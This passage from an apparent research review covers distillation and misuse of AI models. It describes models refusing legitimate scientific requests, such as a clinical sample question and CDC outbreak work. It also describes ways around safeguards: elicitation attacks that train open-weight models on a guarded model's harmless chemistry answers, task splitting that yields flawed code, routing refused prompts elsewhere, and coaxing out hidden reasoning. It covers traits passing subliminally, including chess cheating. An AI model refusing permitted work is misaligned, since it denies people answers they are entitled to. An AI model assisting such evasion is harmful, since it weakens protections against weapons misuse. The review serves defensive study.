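|---|---|
| Chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
| Inorganic synthesis | 7.4% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
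| Biology | 16.9% |
| Organic chemistry without synthesis | 28.6% |
| Organic synthesis | 33.7% |
| Chemical weapons, leaving out the agents in the test | 50.9% |

The biology result probably overstates transfer to chemistry, since one of the eight tasks is really about a biological agent. Some of the other gains from distant subjects may come from general laboratory skills, such as checking a product's purity. Given these caveats, the attack worked well only when the harmless subject was close to the harmful one. The researchers call this somewhat promising for defenders, who might need to restrict only a narrow range of chemistry. That range would still include organic synthesis, a routine part of drug development.

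The last row of the table shows how much protection a developer gets by withholding harmful answers. Training on harmless organic synthesis was about two thirds as effective as training on weapons material. This probably understates the value of safeguards, because the researchers removed the tested agents from the harmful training set. An attacker who could get harmful answers freely would train on the tested agent or just ask about it. Even so, a better teacher model more than offset the protection, since Llama learned more from Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers (71.1%) than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful ones (50.9%).

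### How far to trust the scores

All these results depend on a way to grade weapons instructions without following them. The existing method was a keyword rubric, which counts how many expected technical details, such as temperatures and reagents, appear in an answer. These details came from answers by an unrestricted Claude 3.6 Sonnet, so a student could score well by sounding like Claude. The same problem misled crowd workers in 2023. By the rubric, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap, compared with 38.8% in the main result.

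The 38.8% comes from anchored comparison, a method the researchers developed for this study. A language model (a jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro) splits each task into three or four subgoals and compares the answer on each one with a fixed set of reference answers, the anchors. It checks whether the details are accurate and the steps make sense in order. The final score runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors can contain mistakes, because they serve only as a constant point of comparison.

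The researchers tested both methods by having GPT-4.1 plant realistic mistakes in good answers, such as changing a solvent or swapping two steps. Anchored comparison caught 50.9% of the mistakes and lowered the score, while the rubrics caught 10.5%. Another test used published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemicals. Anchored comparison scored these procedures 4.6, against 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 0.8 for Llama's. The rubrics found 40% of their keywords in the published procedures but 82% in Claude's answers. The procedures were research-level and harder for the models than the weapons tasks, so this test probably makes the rubrics look worse than they are.

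Chemical weapons experts also compared 120 pairs of answers, covering four of the eight tasks, and judged which answer would be more useful to a novice. Anchored comparison picked the same answer as the experts 88% of the time. The rubrics did so 75% of the time, only slightly more often than choosing the longer answer, which matched the experts 72% of the time. Anchored comparison also best predicted how strongly the experts preferred one answer, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54, followed by length at 0.43 and the rubrics at 0.32.

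Length also affected the anchored scores. On the task most sensitive to length, an extra 1,000 characters raised Llama's score by 0.14 points, which the researchers equate to a PGR of about 11%. Doubling an answer from 4,000 to 8,000 characters could therefore have raised PGR by around 44%, even if the chemistry was no better. To prevent this, the researchers steered all the models towards answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded those that were much longer or shorter. By the same conversion, a PGR of 38.8% is an improvement of roughly half a point out of 8.

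The main result holds up reasonably well under these checks. Llama gained little from training on inorganic chemistry answers in the same style and format, so style cannot account for most of the improvement. The method ranks answers well enough to support the claim that the student models improved.

These scores do not show whether anyone could make a weapon, because the experts only judged how useful the written answers were likely to be, and nobody carried out a procedure. Anchored comparison misses about half of planted mistakes, and one wrong solvent can ruin the whole product, so a student's average score can rise while every answer still contains a fatal error. The scores also leave out the difficulty of getting materials and equipment and the skill needed to use them. A PGR of 100% would mean that the student writes instructions as good as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strong model,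 but that would not guarantee success either, since Sonnet scored well below the published procedures in the harmless test.

However, the researchers used a simple form of the attack with one round of fine-tuning. They expect better training tasks, higher-quality answers and reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

### Splitting a task between models

An attacker can also combine a guarded model and an unguarded one without training either. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks consist of a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker gives the hard part to the guarded frontier model and the easy part to a weak model that doesn't refuse.

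One of their experiments tested whether models could produce programs with a deliberate security flaw, like one an attacker might slip into an open-source project. The test set had 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. A Claude 3 model wrote an ordinary program, and then a weak open-weight model edited the flaw into it. With Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, 42.7% of the attempts produced a program that worked and had the flaw. Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused. Llama alone succeeded 2.0% of the time when it wrote the flawed program directly and 3.3% when it did both steps itself, so splitting the task was not enough without the stronger model.

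The benefit varied a lot with the weak model. Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus, but the larger Mixtral 8x7B only rose from 25.3% to 31.3%. The choice of frontier model made less difference. Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the family, and 42.7% with Opus, a difference not much larger than the standard error of each figure. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each program worked and had the flaw, because having security professionals check 12,000 programs would have cost too much. GPT-4 could have misjudged many programs, but its errors would have to be very lopsided to explain the difference between 3% and 43%.

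When a task has no obvious harmless part, Jones and colleagues have the weak model write harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The frontier model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples while attempting the original task. The elicitation attack instead trains the weak model on similar material. To compare the two approaches, Kaunismaa and colleagues put harmless question-and-answer pairs in Llama 3.3 70B's prompt. The best PGR was 17.5%, with 20 examples, and increasing the number to 50 did not help. Training on 5,000 examples in the main experiment gave more than twice that PGR, though the settings differed somewhat.

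A developer can stop an attacker who splits tasks by closing their account, because the attacker has to call the frontier model for each new task. This doesn't stop an attacker who has already trained a student model, since they need access again only to benefit from a better model.

Routing between models already happens outside AI research. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes researchers who asked Claude to help with a grant proposal for making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic blocked the request and later found that the researchers were using a third-party platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model. A platform that switches models after a refusal makes it easy to combine them, though nobody had to split the task in this case.

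### Evidence from biology and hacking

Elicitation attacks may work unusually well or badly in chemistry. The slides by Kaunismaa and colleagues list biology as an open question because it may depend more on knowledge, which the students gained least reliably. No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment in biology or hacking.

The nearest evidence for both cyber and biology comes from task splitting. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a weak model breaks a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, a strong model answers them, and the weak model uses the replies to work out the original answer. This helped the attacker in both fields, modestly on cyber questions and more on biology ones. If biology depends heavily on knowledge, it makes sense that looking up the pieces works well there. Training on the answers may not work as well,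 because a student model has to retain the facts rather than read them in the replies.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on coding and defensive security work did better with exact reasoning traces than with summaries. The experiment compared two kinds of training data, so it does not show how much offensive skill the harmless material added. Debugging and exploit writing overlap, which gives some reason to expect the attack to work at least as well for hacking as for chemistry. A replication in hacking would also be easier to interpret, because researchers could run the student's exploits in an isolated test system and count how many worked.

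### Remedies and their cost to scientists

A developer could block harmless requests in the subjects nearest to the dangerous one. The experiment with the guarded Claude suggests that the block would have to be broad, since blocking nearly all direct synthesis requests was not enough and the developer would have had to block the chemistry of soap and cheese too. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knew Fable 5's wide safety margin would frustrate legitimate biologists and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Such restrictions can also affect people responding to an emergency. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

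Blocked scientists may move to models with fewer safeguards. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports a test using a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, but four open-weight models answered it. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave the best answers from two of them 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of those two answers cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. The test covered only one question graded by one expert, but in this case the refusal denied a legitimate user an answer that anyone could get from an open-weight model.

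Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting customers, so that only those who have proved their identity can use a model's advanced scientific abilities. Established laboratories would have to fill in forms and wait, and students, independent researchers and scientists in countries the developer doesn't serve might not get access at all. An identity check would also presumably have passed many of the people in Anthropic's case studies. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Anthropic as saying that they were working scientists and that the company does not assert they intended harm. In an elicitation attack the requests are harmless too, so neither the customer's credentials nor any single question need look suspicious.

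The developers of open-weight models could act instead, by testing before release how dangerous a model becomes when someone trains it for harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment requires this. OpenAI ran such a test on its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, after which it still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. But the result of such a test depends on the teacher models and training methods available at the time. The same Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap in the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71.1% in the one with Claude 4 Opus. Developers would have to allow for frontier models that do not exist yet, because they cannot recall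 weights that people have already downloaded. If they respond by withholding their models, scientists who turned to open-weight models after closed ones refused them will lose the most.

Developers could also try to make the student harder to teach by removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, or by planting false facts in them, as the slides suggest. Removing knowledge from the training data has worked selectively in protein models, but AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that the effect does not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A scientist using such a model would find gaps near the restricted subject. False facts could do more damage, because a chemist who relied on one might not be able to tell that the developer had planted it.

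## Does a skill that the public tier never shows pass to its copies?

A student model learns only from its teacher's outputs, but those outputs might teach it a skill they never visibly show. Even if safeguards block every exploit a public model could write, and every step towards one, its answers on permitted subjects might still teach a copy about exploits in ways a reader can't see. Researchers have tested for this kind of transfer by giving a teacher a skill, keeping that skill out of the student's training data and checking whether the student learned it. Students partly learned the skill when they started from the same weights as the teacher, but mostly didn't when they started from different ones.

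### Distilling a model that has unlearned a skill

Unlearning is extra training that aims to remove a skill from a finished model. Most methods only suppress the skill. The model stops showing it, but a little fine-tuning brings it back. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that existing methods resist this no better than ordinary safety training does. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a suppressed skill survives when a new model learns from the old one's outputs.

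The researchers used small models so that they could control each one's training data. For the language test, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then made it unlearn Korean. For the arithmetic test, they trained a model on all four operations, then made it unlearn multiplication and division. The most successful of their three unlearning methods trains the model to assign equal probability to every token on the material to be unlearned. Accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

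The researchers then trained a student with random starting weights to match the unlearned model's full probabilities on the original training text, including the forbidden material. To see how much of the skill remained, they fine-tuned the student on the forbidden material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the Korean case. They repeated this at ten learning rates and used the result from the rate that worked best for the attacker. The unlearned models regained the skill quickly. The students took much longer, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the forbidden material.

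In another experiment, the researchers took the model that knew Korean and trained it until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a model that knew only English. It still relearned Korean quickly, but a randomly initialized student trained on the same outputs did not. The skill had survived in the first model's weights without affecting its outputs, so a student trained only on those outputs could not learn it.

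This protection is expensive, because the student went through as many training steps as the original model had. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the unlearned model to erase. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% of the computing power that retraining did. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a label for every document.

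The method worked less well on a real pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B. The forbidden subjects were biology and hacking, tested with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Relearning slowed in both subjects, but the model lost about five points on a test of general knowledge, and other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers shrank the unlearned model's weights by a quarter instead of using a fresh student. They then repaired the model with 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training used, which they think was too little.

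The result is reassuring in one respect, because an outside copier would see less of the teacher than these students did. A customer gets text without the full probabilities. But the students in the main experiments started untrained, while a copier starts from an open-weight model that was trained on much of the same public text as the teacher. Gaps in the teacher's answers do not remove what that model has already learned.

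### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's outputs can carry a trait that no reader could see in them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the model on the remaining lists without giving it the instruction. The second copy often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. In one test with wolves, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

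Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out its core, which concerns a single training step. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on prompt $x$ respond to a small change in each weight. Training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$, so its outputs on $x$ change by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. The student then takes one step towards those outputs. If squared error measures the mismatch and $\eta$ is the step size, the student's weights move by

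$$\Delta_S=\eta\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta_T$$

Multiplying the two movements together shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S=\eta\sum_x\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's movement was a small training step that made the teacher better at some task, the student's step either makes the student better at that task or has no effect.

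*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives an example using a network that reads handwritten digits. The student learned only to match that network's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. It still named 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The theorem does not specify how far the student will move. It also holds only near the starting point, so it guarantees little about a teacher that has moved far from that point during long training. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two copies of $J(x)$, and the result is no longer a sum of squares. The student might then move towards the teacher, away from it or in an unrelated direction.

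In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which fits this account. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student, and the median gain in those students, in percentage points. The first four rows compare models from one family, Pythia.

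| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect was uncommon and usually small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer worked better when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. Such text is closer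 to what a copier collects, and it can carry faint hints of meaning more easily than numbers can.

Subliminal learning is fragile even between identical models. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of only a small set of added weights (LoRA). It also tended to disappear when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing. Tang's group did get transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found the effect nearly absent in one of the three models it tested.

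### From preferences to skills

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a single direction to add to its internal state. That may be enough to make the student favour an animal, but learning a skill could require more.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) first tested a skill that the student could not have had already. They used 50,000 examples to teach a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. The teacher then wrote 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything that contained digits or words from the task. They scored the students by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that a model's predictions explain. The teacher scored 0.92. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens scored 0.38,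 somewhat better than a simple linear formula (0.27). A student trained on the text alone scored 0.00.

The second skill was counting letters in a string of words, which the model could already do, but poorly. Its accuracy was 27.3% before training, while the teacher's was above 95%. Students trained only on the text of 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions reached 44.1% with ordinary settings and 59.8% with settings that strengthened the effect but that the researchers consider unrealistic. Training on ordinary text could therefore improve a weak skill, though it had failed to create a new one in the other test.

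All these students were copies of their teacher's base model. Training Nemotron, a model from another family, on the teacher's answers left its letter-counting accuracy almost unchanged, at 9.8% before and 9.5% afterwards. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

Some knowledge may pass between models of different sizes in the same family. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7B Qwen model on science questions from the ARC-Challenge test and had it write lists of numbers. A 0.6B Qwen student trained on those lists rose from 50.0% to 56.3% on questions that the teacher had not seen, while a student trained on lists from an ordinary teacher fell to 47.4%. On the harder GPQA test, the student of the specially trained teacher scored only 1.5 points, or three questions, higher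 than the student of the ordinary teacher. Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, but their teacher had not improved on it either.

### Outside copiers and developers

Anthropic has not released Fable 5's base model, so an outside copier cannot start from it. In practice, the copier also sees text rather than full probabilities. Fable's answers about cooking should therefore carry almost no trace of a hacking skill that its classifiers always block. A company that sold a stronger model built on the same base as its open-weight model would be more exposed, because a copier could start from matching weights. Copying a copy is unlikely to increase leakage much. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), seven traits usually faded or held steady over repeated rounds of distillation.

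The risk is greater when a developer distils its own restricted model into a cheaper public one, because it can use full probabilities and may build the student from the same network. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher that cheated at chess and trained students on its probabilities over lists of numbers. The students then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Mansurov and colleagues found a similar difference between text and probabilities with teachers trained to refuse any request containing a hidden trigger. Students trained on text refused at most 3% of such requests, while one trained on probabilities refused 85.5%.

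The unlearning experiments suggest a safer procedure. The developer could suppress the dangerous skill in the teacher, distil into a student with fresh weights, and then fine-tune that student on the dangerous subject to see how quickly it learns. This would cost about as much as a new training run, or somewhat less if the student started as a damaged copy of the teacher. But someone who got past the public model's safeguards would find much less of the dangerous skill to copy.

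### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also avoid teaching a model dangerous facts in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models scored near chance on a strict version of WMDP's biology questions, with no apparent loss in other subjects.

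The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data, while attackers can usually undo earlier defences within several hundred steps. But the attack took only 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could continue. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. A frontier model that answered freely could write such data cheaply, so filtering an open-weight model protects more when the strongest commercial models also have safeguards.

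Filtering did not help when the attacker supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract with the question. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material, prevented the models from using the abstracts this way. But every defence failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. The researchers point out that the model adds little if someone can easily find the information with a search tool.

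The researchers also trained models on false documents about biological threats, a possible defense against elicitation attacks. This did little to suppress the models' knowledge of the threats, and filtered models often scored higher afterwards. The researchers suspect that even false biology helped the models guess answers to multiple-choice questions.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026) reports that token-level filtering keeps more useful knowledge and works better as models grow, though the largest models in the experiments had only 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* itself explores whether developers can use dangerous documents during pretraining to make a model harder to fine-tune on their subject later.

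Developers could use the same idea to build tiers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model with access to a database of restricted documents. According to the token-filtering study, a developer could also train the missing material back in without starting again. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that uses a single training run to produce versions of a model with different knowledge. The researchers isolated knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in an 800-million-parameter model, and could remove it as effectively as filtering would. A jailbreak could not extract knowledge that the public tier lacked. Withholding knowledge would probably work better for biology than for hacking, because much of a model's hacking skill seems to come from general ability with code.

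### Missing facts, suppressed skills and general reasoning

A copier's gain from the public tier depends on what the student lacks. If the student lacks a fact, the teacher's output usually has to include it, since text about other subjects gives the student almost no way to work out a particular reagent or temperature. The teacher's full probabilities can reveal more than its text. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025), a small network memorised labels for a set of points. The labels were random, so no rule could predict them. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points got about half of the others right, compared with about 30% for a student trained only on the labels. In a test with sums, some students recovered every memorised answer that had been held back. But these networks were tiny, and in the sums test the leak disappeared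 when the researchers sharpened the probabilities until one answer had almost all the weight, which is closer to what ordinary text gives a student.

If the student already has the skill in a weak or suppressed form, it needs much less from the teacher. The training material doesn't have to demonstrate the skill, as the letter-counting experiment showed for models with a shared base. When the bases differ, related content can have the same effect, which probably explains much of the 39% gain from harmless chemistry answers. Unlearning the skill in the open-weight model may not prevent this. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), attackers with access to the original model retrained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activity. One standard unlearning method failed almost completely, but a newer one resisted the attack much better.

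General reasoning is the hardest ability to withhold, because the public tier shows it in every useful answer, and DeepSeek's distilled models showed how well it can be learned from text. It also makes missing facts less of an obstacle, since a model that reasons well can use a document it has never seen. That would help a copier more with hacking, where people publish many detailed accounts of exploits, than with biological weapons, which require some laboratory skills that no document fully teaches.

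## What have real copying campaigns obtained?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government have all accused other companies, most of them Chinese, of distilling American models on a large scale. Such an accusation can include up to three claims: that a company queried the model, that it trained its own model on the answers, and that this training gave its model a particular skill. So far the accusers have published a lot about queries, less about training and almost nothing about skills. The developer of the queried model can check the queries against its own records, but it rarely sees what happens to the answers afterwards. Tracing a skill to those answers is even harder, because the cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without them, and only the accused company could do that.

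### Anthropic's first count

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and a reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy networks, in which resellers pool many accounts to give barred customers access to a model.

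MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, seeking to copy Claude's ability to write software and use tools autonomously. Anthropic identified the company from its servers and the technical details attached to each request, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

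Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges. It sought similar skills, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. It sent requests through hundreds of accounts of different types, and Anthropic matched the requests' metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

DeepSeek's share was much smaller, at over 150,000 exchanges. Some drew out Claude's reasoning, for example by asking it to explain the thinking behind a finished answer. In others, Claude graded answers against a scoring guide, producing the kind of grades used as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers.

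These numbers are large compared with what distillation can require. Llama 3.3 70B closed 39% of its gap on chemical weapons tasks after training on about 5,000 harmless answers. But counts of exchanges and training examples aren't directly comparable, because a single programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and an exchange that returns only a grade gives the student model no worked solution to imitate.

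Anthropic probably has good evidence that the queries were made, since it has the records and says that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. But it did not publish the metadata, so outsiders have to trust its attributions. It also has an interest in the matter, because the accused companies are competitors and it already supported restricting chip exports to China. In the same post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions.

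Other American developers have made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication.

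### Larger campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main activity, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning on software and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Passing customers' requests to Claude and saving some of the answers |
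| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Passing on selected customers' requests and collecting Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning and cleaning it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' sessions through Claude |

The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and some of the traffic served a purpose besides training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed customers the replies as if Kimi had written them. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. Moonshot may have used the rest only to give customers better answers than Kimi could.

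Zhipu's total includes a lot of data processing. In ten days in June, it sent over 3 million requests, most of which had Claude tidy up answers Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also used Claude to score and filter training data, write tasks and judge other models' outputs. This can improve a student model, but the student would learn from material that Claude edited or selected, some of which may have come from other models.

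Query counts can also miss training data, because a company can buy records of other people's conversations without having any accounts of its own. SenseTime, the sixth company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and resellers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none from China. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to harvest conversations. That is plausible, although reselling access can also be a business in itself.

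Anthropic has more evidence of training in this report than it had in February, because several companies used Claude as an engineering assistant. SenseTime had Claude write the distillation pipeline, the software that turns collected answers into training data, and then launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba had Claude help build its internal systems for developing models. A developer can learn from such requests what a copier does with the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows this or estimate how much the models improved.

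All seven companies targeted publicly available models. Anthropic saw no attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It says the campaigns it attributed to specific companies targeted its Opus models, and it mentions an attempt on Fable 5 only in Zhipu's case. The record therefore mostly covers the copying of models weaker than the restricted tier.

### OpenAI's July campaign

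OpenAI disclosed a similar campaign on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Its operators wanted the models' reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. They manipulated the models into repeating the hidden text in a visible form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern from 4,000 users, about four prompts each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

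OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of it was connected. There were 15,000 suspicious users, but the number who worked for Moonshot could be much lower. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more, citing security. OpenAI described the activity as "consistent with" distillation, a more cautious claim than saying Moonshot had trained a model on the results.

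### The US advisory and its dates

In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say distillation is the core of these companies' model development.

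The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later, so they could not have contributed to the original R1. The oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. The other later models include Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Gemini 2.5 models, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

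Some of the listed models don't fit the agencies' own time window either. The version of GPT-5 tested in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) is labelled 7 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September. Two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names, but they probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated both models under the same names during 2025, releasing a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August, and further versions of V3 after that. Newer American models could have contributed to some of these updates. But the agencies do not distinguish between versions, and they describe R1 as "released in early 2025". They may have combined a list of every model DeepSeek ever queried with the names of its two best-known products.

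Despite the error, DeepSeek could have trained on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were both available before V3 and R1. But the list is poor evidence of which data went into which model, and it makes the agencies' other statements of this kind less convincing. Their list for Moonshot, for example, includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model that Moonshot could have used without a proxy or a fraudulent account.

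China rejected the advisory. Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears". According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them. It also described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry mostly defended the practice, and did not address the alleged fake accounts or say whether any of the six companies had queried the models.

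### Did Moonshot distil Fable 5 into Kimi K3?

The US government says that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. This accusation matters most for tiered release. If it is right, some abilities of a model with a restricted tier have already passed into a model that anyone can download.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) describes Moonshot's K3 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, that came close to the best American models on popular tests. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Fable 5 on another. On 22 July, six days after K3's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim in the September advisory, writing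 that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

The dispute is largely about timing.

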